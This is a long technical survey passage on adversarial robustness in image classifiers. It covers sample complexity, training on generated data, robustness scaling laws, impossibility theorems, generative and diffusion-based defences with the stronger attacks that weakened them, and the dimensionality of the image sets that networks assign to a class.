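Schmidt and colleagues used a simple model to show that robust learning can require far more examples than ordinary learning. Each example x is a list of d numbers with a label y of +1 or −1:

x = y·θ + σ·noise

Here θ is a fixed list of numbers with Euclidean length √d, and the noise is normally distributed and independent for each number. The learner has to estimate θ from n labelled examples. A simple method is to compute w, the average of y·x over the examples, and label a new x by the sign of w·x.

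Suppose that d is 10,000, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 6. Even someone who knew θ would guess the label correctly from a single number only 57% of the time. But 10,000 numbers together reveal a lot about the label, and one training example is enough to learn from. With n = 1, w is θ plus noise six times as large, yet w·x has the correct sign for about 99.7% of new examples, because the noise mostly cancels out in the sum.

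An attacker who can change each number by up to ε can lower the score by ε‖w‖₁, and the noise in the weights does not cancel out in this sum of absolute values. Before the attack, the score in favour of the correct label averages 10,000. With one training example (n = 1), the weights average about 4.9 in absolute value, so an attack with ε = 0.25 lowers the score by about 12,100 and the classifier mislabels roughly 70% of the attacked examples. If the classifier used θ itself as its weights, they would have size 1, so the same attack would lower the score by only 2,500 and cause practically no errors. Averaging five training examples removes enough of the noise to bring the error rate under attack below 1%.

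The gap grows with the number of dimensions. With a million numbers per example and σ increased to 19, one training example is still enough for ordinary accuracy above 99%, but the same robust accuracy takes about 23 examples. Schmidt and colleagues prove that averaging needs at most a constant times ε²√d examples. They also prove that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples, any learning algorithm has an average error rate under attack of about one half or more.

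The lower limit holds for every algorithm because a few examples give the learner little information about θ, so its best guess for each entry is close to zero. An attacker who has seen the training examples can compute the same guesses. If they are all smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract them from every example of class +1 and add them to every example of class −1. The learner then cannot tell the two classes apart using what it knows about θ.

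In the model of Schmidt and colleagues, the most accurate classifier is also robust, and the learner fails to find it only because it has too little data. In the shape-and-texture example, by contrast, the most accurate classifier was fragile no matter how many pictures it trained on.

The amount of data needed also depends on the kind of image. In a second model, every number is either +1 or −1 and agrees with the pattern of its class slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds every number to +1 or −1 needs only one example, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. Rounding also works for MNIST digits, which are nearly black and white, but not for colour photographs. Adding a rounding step to an MNIST network gave almost the best robustness then known for ε = 0.1.

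### Unlabelled and generated pictures

Labelled photographs are expensive, but a network can learn to give a picture and its altered versions the same label without being told what that label is. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, used this in a method with three steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the labelled pictures.
2. Use it to guess labels for a large set of unlabelled pictures.
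3. Train a new network on both sets with adversarial training.

They proved that this works in the model of Schmidt and colleagues. The learner needs only as many labelled examples as ordinary learning does, and the rest of its data can be unlabelled. The guessed labels are right more often than wrong, so their errors partly cancel out and the average still points towards θ.

Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 pictures to CIFAR-10's training data from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 comes. Robust accuracy at 8/255 was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for a network trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10 alone. In a similar experiment with photographs of house numbers, using true labels instead of guessed ones added at most 1 percentage point.

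A network trained on the extra pictures without adversarial training reached 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. Eleven times as many pictures therefore did not improve robustness by themselves, which partly answers Shalizi's question of whether networks just need many more images.

Extra training images help only if they resemble the original ones. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that increasing the number of extra images from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points. But as the researchers took more images from a large collection, the added images became less likely to show objects from CIFAR-10's ten classes.

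Diffusion models can generate an unlimited number of suitable pictures. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues generated 50 million with a newer diffusion model than earlier researchers had used. The table compares results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent. The last three networks have the same design.

| Extra training pictures | Attack used in the test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
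|---|---|---|---|
| None | Projected gradient descent | 84.9 | 55.4 |
| 500,000 unlabelled photographs | Projected gradient descent | 89.7 | 62.5 |
| None | AutoAttack | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 100 million from an older diffusion model | AutoAttack | 88.74 | 66.11 |
| 50 million from a newer diffusion model | AutoAttack | 93.25 | 70.69 |

The newer diffusion model had trained only on CIFAR-10, so its pictures contained no information from other photographs. They added the model's estimate of what lies between the 50,000 originals. People cannot tell the two diffusion models' pictures apart, yet the newer model's pictures gave better results with half as many. On CIFAR-100, generated pictures helped Wang and colleagues raise robust accuracy to 42.67%, compared with 30.03% for a network of the same design trained without generated pictures.

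Training a classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representations of images during adversarial training can also help. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* reports consistent gains from this method.

### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach could go. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on between 5 million and 100 million generated pictures. They then fitted a formula for the loss, which combined errors on clean and attacked test pictures:

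L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as it trains on more pictures. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited pictures. B and E depend on the quality of the pictures, which Bartoldson and colleagues measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real pictures that would be 0 for a perfect set. Their seven sets had FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54.

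The formula gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger network and more pictures. With good pictures, both should grow at about the same rate, so with a hundred times as much computation, the network should be about ten times as large and train on about ten times as many pictures. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' best network was too large. A network less than a third of its size reached 71.59% robust accuracy with the same amount of computation. A larger training run on 500 million examples reached 73.71%.

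The formula also predicts that robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with perfect generated images. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is nearly a billion times as many operations as the best network had used, which was slightly more than 10²¹.

The prediction is uncertain because it extends far beyond the measurements, and because Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula to one family of convolutional networks and one training method. A better design or method could follow a different curve. They conclude that progress requires more efficient training and better designs, because without them the computation needed would be too great.

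### Altered pictures that mislead people

To find out why robust accuracy might level off at 90%, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 attacked pictures that their best network had mislabelled. Three members of the team labelled each picture and rated their confidence as high or low. GPT-4 also labelled the pictures.

The people labelled about 64% of these pictures correctly on average, and each did at least 21% worse than on the unaltered versions. If they had also correctly labelled the 7,371 attacked pictures that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit. On the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

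Bartoldson and colleagues counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid pictures. In 39% of these, the attack had made the picture look like a different object, so most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The others no longer showed any clear object.

These images undermine the usual measure of robust accuracy, which assumes that an image keeps its label after any change within the perturbation budget. An attack on a robust network can change what a small image shows with a budget of only 8/255, and a classifier should not have to give the changed image its original label.

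However, wrong labels explain only a minority of the network's errors, because the other 1,902 pictures it mislabelled were still recognisable. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy was 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people.

The close match between the human score and the predicted limit may be partly a coincidence. The study had only three human participants, and an attack on another network would have produced different images. The attack was also designed to fool the network, so the human score doesn't show how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them.

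### Training for longer

Haldar, Xing and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (2026) that ordinary training stops too early to find a robust network. Gradient descent uses the same step size in every direction. The step size has to be small because the loss curves sharply in directions where the data vary a lot, and a large step would overshoot. Where the data vary little, the loss is nearly flat, so small steps make very slow progress.

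In two kinds of linear network, the number of training steps needed to learn the off-manifold weights provably grows with the square of the ratio between on-manifold and off-manifold variation. If the data vary 100 times as much along the manifold as off it, learning these weights takes about 10,000 times as many steps as it would if the variation were equal.

When the classes overlap along the manifold, training soon separates most images by their on-manifold differences, and the loss becomes so small that training seems to be finished. But the network can separate the remaining images only by their off-manifold differences, which it has hardly begun to learn. Adversarial training speeds up this learning because the altered images vary more in off-manifold directions.

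Longer training can help even in the two-number example, where the weight on x2 never changes. With the loss log(1 + e^(−w1)), the weight w1 on the useful number x1 keeps growing, but more and more slowly. It rises from 1 to 10, the same as the weight on x2, after about 22,000 steps of size 1. An attacker then needs an ε of 0.5 instead of 0.09. But w1 would take about 485 million steps to reach 20.

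Second-order training avoids the slow progress by using the curvature of the loss to take larger steps where the loss is flat. Calculating the curvature exactly takes too much computation for large networks, so Haldar and colleagues used an approximation called KFAC.

An earlier version of their paper, *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024), reports that longer training improved robustness without adversarial training. The training loss was close to zero after about 10 passes through the data, but robust accuracy kept rising for hundreds more. With KFAC, it reached about 80% on MNIST at ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes of first-order training produced about 60% at 8/255, compared with 44% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. Networks with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales the activity inside a network, did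 not improve.

These figures come from a weak attack. Haldar and colleagues ran projected gradient descent from a single starting point, with only four steps of 2/255 for a budget of 8/255. Four steps of that size can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the budget only if they all go in the same direction. Bartoldson and colleagues used 40 steps to measure robust accuracy for their scaling law.

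More attack steps might not be enough to test these networks properly. Long training with a loss near zero makes a network extremely confident, which makes the gradient of the loss tiny. If the correct label's score leads the others by more than about 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. The network then seems robust even if an adversarial image is nearby. This could also explain the results with batch normalisation, which may keep the scores from growing as large.

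*Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (2022) describes networks with this problem, which did well against an attack that followed the gradient of the usual loss but not against the other attacks in AutoAttack. One small network labelled only 0.02% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under the full AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), which introduced AutoAttack, recommends it as the minimum test for any new defence. Until the long-trained networks pass such a test, their 60% is weak evidence that ordinary training can produce robustness.

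### Whether theorems rule out success

Some theorems seem to imply that no amount of data or training can remove adversarial vulnerability. They rely on concentration of measure, the fact that in many dimensions, nearly every point in a space lies close to any set that fills half of it. This also explains the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found in their experiments with spheres.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) applies this to the cube of all pictures with n values between 0 and 1. The theorem has two assumptions about a class, say "bus":

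- The classifier labels at most half of the cube "bus". At most one class can fail to meet this condition.
- No region of the cube contains more than U times as large a share of bus pictures as of uniform random noise.

Then, for a random bus picture, the probability that the classifier mislabels it or some picture within a Euclidean distance ε of it is at least

1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The fraction is the largest possible share of the cube that lies farther than ε from every point with another label. Multiplying it by U gives the largest possible share of buses in that safe region.

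If U and ε are both 1, the probability is at least 99.3% for any n. A distance of 1 is small in a cube with many dimensions. The longest diagonal of the CIFAR-10 cube, for example, is about 55. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises the theorem as showing that the probability approaches 1 as n grows, provided U stays bounded. For Euclidean distance, this holds only if ε also grows, for example as a fixed share of the diagonal.

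The assumption about U fails for real pictures. At a distance of 1.74, which corresponds to a change of 8/255 in every value of a CIFAR-10 picture, the theorem guarantees something only if U is below about 146,000. U would exceed that limit if each of the picture's 3,072 values stayed within a fixed 99.5% of its range, and photographs occupy a far smaller part of the cube than that. The theorem also guarantees nothing about attacks that may change each value by at most 8/255, since the formula gives a negative number for ε = 8/255.

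*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a very small part of the space. Suppose that all pictures lie in an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, and that a set of bus pictures keeps the label "bus" after any change of length up to ε. The region labelled "bus" must then include a margin of ε around the set. If the margin fits inside the ball, the set can fill at most a share (1 − ε)ⁿ of the ball's volume. For CIFAR-10, when the smallest ball that holds the cube is scaled to radius 1, a distance of 1.74 becomes an ε of about 0.063, and the share is at most about 10⁻⁸⁶.

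Natural images are probably this concentrated. Concentration makes a robust classifier possible but doesn't guarantee that one exists, because two classes could occupy thin sets that lie very close together. It can also make ordinary training less likely to find a robust classifier, because it leaves the network with the harmful leftover weights that Melamed and colleagues studied.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) prove in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that, with a probability of at least 95%, a single gradient step can flip the label that a two-class convolutional network gives to a picture. For a typical picture with d values, the length of the step is the length of the picture divided by √d, up to a constant factor. An earlier theorem, in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), allowed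 layers of any width but required larger changes.

The proof compares the size of the network's output with the size of its gradient. Suppose the output's sign determines the label, its absolute value is at most a, and its gradient has a length of at least C. If the gradient changes by no more than C/3 nearby, the slope along the attacker's path is at least 2C/3. Moving a distance of 2a/C along that path then changes the output by at least 4a/3, which is enough to reverse its sign.

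"Most" in the paper's title refers to networks with randomly chosen weights, before any training. The theorem also requires a fixed number of layers, layers that do not widen too much, and smooth activation functions. The smoothness requirement excludes ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel expect a similar result to hold for it. The theorem is consistent with the finding by Shamir and colleagues that a CIFAR-10 network's decision boundary was already close to the test pictures before training began. The theorem doesn't limit what training can achieve, because training replaces the random weights the proof depends on.

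## Training a model of the pictures as well as the labels

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues conjectured that generative classifiers would be harder to fool than ordinary ones, but they could not yet test this. An ordinary classifier learns only p(y | x), the probability of each label y given a picture x. A generative classifier learns the joint probability p(x, y), which also gives p(x), the probability of the picture. If p(x) is very low, the classifier can discount the label.

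### Bayes' rule and improbable pictures

A generative classifier usually has a model of p(x | y) for each class, which measures how probable the picture is among pictures of that class. Bayes' rule turns these values into label probabilities:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x), where p(x) is the sum of p(x | y) · p(y) over all classes

Suppose that a picture is a single number and that buses and ostriches are equally common. Within each class, the number follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the mean is +1 for buses and −1 for ostriches. At x = 1, the probability density is 0.798 for buses and 0.00027 for ostriches, so the probability of "bus" is 99.97%. At x = 10, both densities are almost zero, but the density for buses is e⁸⁰ times the density for ostriches, so the probability of "bus" is even closer to 100%. Only p(x), the density for both classes combined,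 shows that x = 10 is abnormal, because it is about 10⁷⁰ times lower there than at x = 1.

One way to discount the label is to add a small constant to each class's density before comparing the densities. With a constant of 0.01, the probability of "bus" falls to 98.7% at x = 1 and to 50% at x = 10, which is no better than guessing.

Bayes' rule alone doesn't make a classifier robust to slight changes in a picture. Even with a perfect model of each class, it gives the fragile classifier in the shape-and-texture example, with weights of 4 and 400. The dog with the altered texture is about 1,500 times less probable than an average one, so a generative classifier could reject it but could not recover the label "dog" from these two measurements.

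### One model for each digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, tested the idea on handwritten digits. For each digit, they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to represent pictures by short codes. Its decoder, G, turns a code z of eight numbers back into a picture. To label a picture x, their classifier, ABS, searches for the code with which each decoder reproduces x best. The score for digit c is

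max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − penalty(z) ]

where the penalty is larger for unusual codes. ABS then adds a constant to discount improbable pictures, as in the example above.

A small change to a picture can change these scores only slightly. Suppose the closest 7 that the decoders can produce is 3 away from a picture, and the closest version of any other digit is 6 away. If an attacker moves the picture by ε, the 7 is at most 3 + ε away and the other digit is at least 6 − ε away. Ignoring the penalty, a change shorter than 1.5 therefore cannot alter the label. With a more careful version of this argument, Schott and colleagues guarantee robustness to changes up to a Euclidean length that averages 0.69 across the MNIST test set.

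The score also weights every pixel equally, including pixels that vary little in the training pictures. This probably helps avoid the large weights that a perfect model would put on faint patterns.

The table compares ABS with an ordinary network and with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Binary ABS first rounds every pixel to black or white. Each cell gives the percentage of digits labelled correctly under the strongest of many attacks on each picture.

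| Test | Ordinary network | Mądry and colleagues | ABS | Binary ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 99.1 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Euclidean length up to 1.5 | 8 | 35 | 80 | 39 |
| Every pixel changed by up to 0.3 | 0 | 88 | 8 | 77 |
| Up to 12 pixels changed completely | 19 | 0 | 78 | 82 |

ABS was much more robust to changes limited in Euclidean length, but almost useless when an attacker could change every pixel by 0.3. Binary ABS did well on that test, but much of this was due to rounding alone, since an ordinary network with rounding reached 64%. The adversarially trained network was best only on the kind of change it had trained on. When a change made ABS misclassify a picture, the altered picture usually looked like something between two digits.

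Schott and colleagues also tested ABS with fooling images. They started from random noise and used gradient ascent to search for images that a classifier would label "1" with at least 90% confidence. The search produced unrecognisable images for the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one, but not for ABS. Adding a constant to an ordinary network's scores in the same way did not help, so the protection seems to require a model of the pictures.

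The search for codes makes it hard to compute a gradient, so attacks may have missed some errors. Schott and colleagues tried to compensate with attacks that need no gradient and with one that uses the decoders to move a digit towards another class. The true robustness to changes of limited Euclidean length must lie between their guarantee and the measured results, in which the median successful attack changed the image by a distance of 2.3.

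ABS takes a lot of computation because, for each of the ten digits, it tries 8,000 random codes and then improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. It also did poorly on photographs, with a clean accuracy of 54% in a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10.

### When the wrong pictures are more probable

Larger generative models were soon found to give some unfamiliar pictures a higher p(x) than familiar ones, which is a problem for using p(x) to recognise unfamiliar pictures. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that can calculate a picture's density exactly, on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 test pictures averaged 3.46 bits per dimension, and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.39. Fewer bits mean a higher density, so Glow gave the house numbers a higher density than the test pictures, by a factor of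 about 2³³⁰⁰ over a picture's 3,072 values. Uniformly coloured images scored 0.59, which is a higher density still.

Other kinds of generative model trained on CIFAR-10, including a PixelCNN like the one in PixelDefend, also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Averaging five copies of Glow did not help. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

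A picture can have a high density without resembling a typical training picture. Suppose that each of 3,072 values follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The logarithm of a picture's density is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. That sum is about 3,072 for a typical training picture. If another dataset has the same mean but a variance of only 0.8, the sum for a typical picture from it is about 2,458, which makes the density about 10¹³³ times as high. The density is highest for the picture with every value at 0, but a random draw would almost never come near that picture, because there are far more pictures at larger distances from it.

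Pictures of house numbers have roughly the same average colours as CIFAR-10 pictures, but their variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues derived an approximation that predicts a higher density for the house numbers than for CIFAR-10, whatever weights the model has learned. They also made pictures more probable just by moving their pixel values towards grey.

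A rule that rejects improbable pictures may catch rough static but accept a plain grey square. It might also accept some of the smooth patterns that Nguyen and colleagues evolved, and an attacker could search for fooling images to which the model assigns a high probability density. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the models learn low-level statistics more than the content of pictures. That would also explain why PixelDefend's model assigned low probability to attacked pictures, since attacks add fine irregularities. Other measures computed from generative models can detect unfamiliar pictures better than probability density alone.

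### Purifying a picture with a diffusion model

Purification, the approach of PixelDefend, uses a generative model to turn an altered bus back into a normal one before an ordinary classifier labels it. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model as follows:

1. Shrink the pixel values slightly and add random noise, to get √α · x + √(1 − α) · noise.
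2. Remove the noise in many small steps with the diffusion model.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked pictures more alike. But too much noise removes the object, so robust accuracy first rises and then falls as noise increases.

DiffPure's denoising steps have to remove most of the attack's change, because the added noise does not erase it. At the main setting for CIFAR-10, the noise added to each value has a standard deviation (σ) of about 0.17 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, more than five times a change of 8/255. But a change of 8/255 in every value has a total length of 1.7, or ten times σ, so noisy copies of the altered picture hardly overlap with noisy copies of the original in the direction of the attack.

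On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure had 89.0% clean accuracy and 70.6% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best comparable adversarially trained network without extra data had 65.2% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, DiffPure with a standard classifier had 40.9% robust accuracy at 4/255.

Purification does not require retraining the classifier and is not designed for a particular kind of attack. In another test, DiffPure had 55.0% robust accuracy against small geometric distortions, compared with 4.8% for a network adversarially trained on changes to pixel values. However, all these results depended on how well the attacks could follow the gradient through the purifier.

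### What stronger attacks found

An attacker who knows about DiffPure needs the gradient of the whole system, including dozens of denoising steps. Storing every step takes a lot of memory, so Nie and colleagues calculated the gradient by solving a separate equation. This method is exact in theory, but errors in the numerical solver make the gradient inaccurate.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) attacked a shortened version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps, so they could calculate its gradient directly. Because purification is random, they averaged the gradient over 20 runs. They tested the resulting pictures on the full purifier. In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023) used the exact gradient.

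In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) also calculated the exact gradient, using little memory. Their program saves the picture after each denoising step, then works backwards, recalculating one step at a time. This roughly doubles the computing time. The table shows DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent.

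| Test | How the attack worked | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack, gradient from a separate equation | 70.6 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | AutoAttack, gradient of a shortened purifier | 63.6 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | Projected gradient descent, gradient of a shortened purifier | 46.8 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | Exact gradient, larger classifier | 44.5 |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Projected gradient descent, exact gradient | 41.8 |

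Nie and colleagues, Lee and Kim, and Du and colleagues each tested only about 510 pictures, so differences of two or three points between their results may be due to chance. The drop from 70.6% to the low forties is much too large to be chance.

Other purifiers lost even more robust accuracy. Lee and Kim cut that of GDMP, another diffusion purifier, from 75.6% to 24.1%. A purifier that uses an energy-based model, a different kind of generative model, had 54.9% in its original test, but Du and colleagues found 6.1%. On 100 ImageNet pictures attacked with a budget of 4/255, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 22%.

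Randomness can also make an attack look more successful than it is. If a tester purifies a picture repeatedly during the attack and stops at the first error, that error may be luck. Du and colleagues therefore purified each finished adversarial image 50 times and combined the results. With this check, DiffPure's robust accuracy against an earlier attack, *DiffAttack* (2023), was 61.6% rather than the reported 46.9%. Their own attack still reduced it to about 42%.

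DiffPure retains some robustness, since the ordinary classifier alone would have a robust accuracy of about 0%. Its remaining robust accuracy is close to the 44% of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. With 50 purifications per picture, its clean accuracy is 93%, against that network's 87%. The best adversarially trained networks, however, reach about 75% robust accuracy.

### Why purification does not fully recover the bus

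Chen and colleagues observed that attacks could not make the diffusion model turn a picture of an object into a picture of another class. The purified picture of a bus still looked like a bus, but enough of the perturbation remained to mislead the classifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) similarly reports that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and mostly smooths or redirects it.

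Schott and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2018. They argued that purification leaves the classifier as fragile as before, so if pictures vary naturally, an attacker can usually find an input that the purifier turns into a picture the classifier gets wrong. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure became more robust when they replaced the ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one.

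The robustness of diffusion purification also depends on which pictures its diffusion model was trained on. Du and colleagues tested one version on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was 35.5% when the diffusion model was trained on CIFAR-10, 7.7% when it was trained on the FOOD dataset, and 37.9% when it was trained on CINIC10, which combines pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Purification offers no obvious protection against fooling images, because it moves static towards more probable pictures and the classifier then has to label the result. It is also slow. Nie and colleagues say DiffPure is unsuitable for tasks that need an immediate answer.

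### Using the diffusion model as the classifier

Chen and colleagues blamed DiffPure's weakness largely on the ordinary classifier, so they removed it and used Bayes' rule with a diffusion model instead. Their method adds known noise to a picture and has the diffusion model estimate that noise once for each class, assuming each time that the picture belongs to that class. Let E_y be the average squared error for class y, with different noise levels weighted differently. The probability of the label is

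p(y | x) = e^(−E_y) / (sum of e^(−E_c) over all classes c)

This works because the error approximates −log p(x | y), apart from a constant. If the error is 10 for "bus" and 12 for "ostrich", and these are the only classes, the probability of "bus" is 88%.

In theory, a perfect diffusion model would choose the class whose real examples lie closest to the picture, using a weighted average over noise levels, so a small change to the picture could have only a small effect. Real diffusion models are less accurate, so Chen and colleagues first adjust the picture to make it more probable, which is a kind of purification. They also redesigned the network to estimate the noise for all classes at once, because running it separately for each class takes too long.

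"Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model" reports 75.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attack can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, which was 4.8 points higher than the best adversarially trained network at the time. The advantage was more than 30 points against kinds of attack that the other methods had not trained on.

These figures come from AutoAttack with gradients adapted to the classifier. Lee and Kim found AutoAttack weaker than projected gradient descent against random purifiers, but Chen and colleagues measured very little randomness in their method's gradients, so this is less of a concern. Their method also begins by adjusting the picture, and Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) warn in *TARO* that tests of such methods can greatly overstate robustness if the attack does not follow the gradient through every adjustment.

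The classifier doesn't carry out the proposal by Nguyen and colleagues, because p(x) cancels out of its formula. If static had errors of 500 for "bus" and 502 for "ostrich", the probability of "bus" would again be 88%. To reject static, the classifier would also have to use the size of the errors, but the results for house numbers show that a density estimate can be a poor guide to whether a picture is familiar.

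### Generative defences in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still trying to improve purification. Wesego and Rooshenas's method, TARO, combines a heavily denoised version of the picture, u_c, with a lightly denoised one, u_f. The heavily denoised version contains less of the attack but may lack details of the object. TARO repeatedly moves the picture towards

u_c + γ(u_f − u_c)

where γ controls how much detail to restore. Wesego and Rooshenas report better robust accuracy than earlier diffusion purifiers when the attacker can change each pixel value by a limited amount, but say that changes of limited Euclidean length are harder to remove. They also cite an attack called DiffBreak, which makes smooth changes across a picture and defeats standard diffusion purification.

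*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purification beyond photographs, on images of web pages that AI agents read while shopping online. Against attackers who did not know the defence, agents were 40.0% accurate when they first compressed the image as a JPEG and 39.6% accurate when they added random noise. An adaptive attack lowered these figures to 8.3% and 12.1%.

An option that needs less compute is to train a small classifier on the internal activity of an existing diffusion model. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) reports meaningful robustness from this method without full adversarial training, though accuracy on both clean and adversarial images is lower than that of the best adversarially trained networks.

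*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* notes that diffusion classifiers make errors similar to people's and rely less on misleading patterns in the training data. But the networks that do best on RobustBench still depend on adversarial training.

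## Robustly trained networks compared with human viewers

Networks are expected to label an altered picture of a bus as a bus because people still see a bus in it, so human vision is the standard. Even the best networks fall short of this standard. On adversarial images that remained recognisable, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network was about 17 percentage points less accurate than their estimate for people. Their test covered only small changes to photographs. Other experiments have compared networks with people on a much wider range of images, and some have tested whether people can be fooled too.

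### The set of images that a network calls a cat

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli studied all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class c and define it as

all images x with p(c | x) > 0.9

where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to c. For a CIFAR-10 network, x can be any list of 3,072 values between 0 and 1, including static.

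To sample the set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and repeatedly change its pixels in the direction that raises the probability of c, until that probability passes 0.9. Most of the samples are fooling images, like those Nguyen and colleagues made.

In the strict mathematical sense, every such set has all 3,072 dimensions, because an image with more than 90% confidence can change very slightly in any direction and still have more than 90%. Salvatore and colleagues therefore measure how widely the samples spread. They find the D perpendicular directions along which the samples vary independently of one another, with variances λ₁ to λ_D, and compute the participation ratio:

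(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 36/18, or 2, rather than 3, because one direction has most of the variance.

The other measure uses the distances from each sample to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a set with d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first with probability 1/2^d. This happens a quarter of the time in two dimensions, but about once in a million in 20 dimensions. The measured ratios of the two distances therefore give an estimate of d. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so the figures for networks are lower bounds.

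| Set of images | Values per image | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 | about 20 |
| One class of a standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| One class of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | at least 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 | not reported |
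| One class of a standard ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 | not reported |
| One text description in CLIP | 150,528 | over 135,000 | at least 3,450 |

The volume of a set typically grows exponentially with its dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks assign exponentially more images to a class than people do. However, the figure of 10 describes only the photographs in CIFAR-10. People would also call many drawings and grainy photographs cats, and the study did not measure the larger set that includes them.

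CLIP scores the similarity between a picture and a text description, and Salvatore and colleagues counted any image scoring at least 0.6 as a match. Photographs typically score about 0.3 with a vague description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. The images that reached 0.6 looked like noise. When the researchers replaced the description with a meaningless string of letters, the set of matching images had the same dimension, within measurement error. Training on a huge collection of captioned pictures had therefore not stopped CLIP from matching noise-like images to text.

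For the most robust networks, the samples for some classes were recognisable. For a network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" looked like those animals, and these classes had the lowest participation ratios of the ten (140, 133 and 80). For a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and no sample was recognisable. Adversarial training thus seems to reduce the range of meaningless images that a network labels with high confidence, although its objective does not include them. The 90% confidence threshold matters here, because Sehwag and colleagues, whose attack did not have to reach it, needed a budget of only 8/255 to make an adversarially trained network give most noise images a label of their choice.

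### From high dimension to nearby errors

Salvatore and colleagues argue that high dimension causes adversarial vulnerability. If the set of images that a network classifies as "cat" extends in nearly every direction, it must pass close to any picture, including one of a dog.

They calculate this effect for a simplified set, a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions around a random centre. For images with D values, the average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about

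(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²
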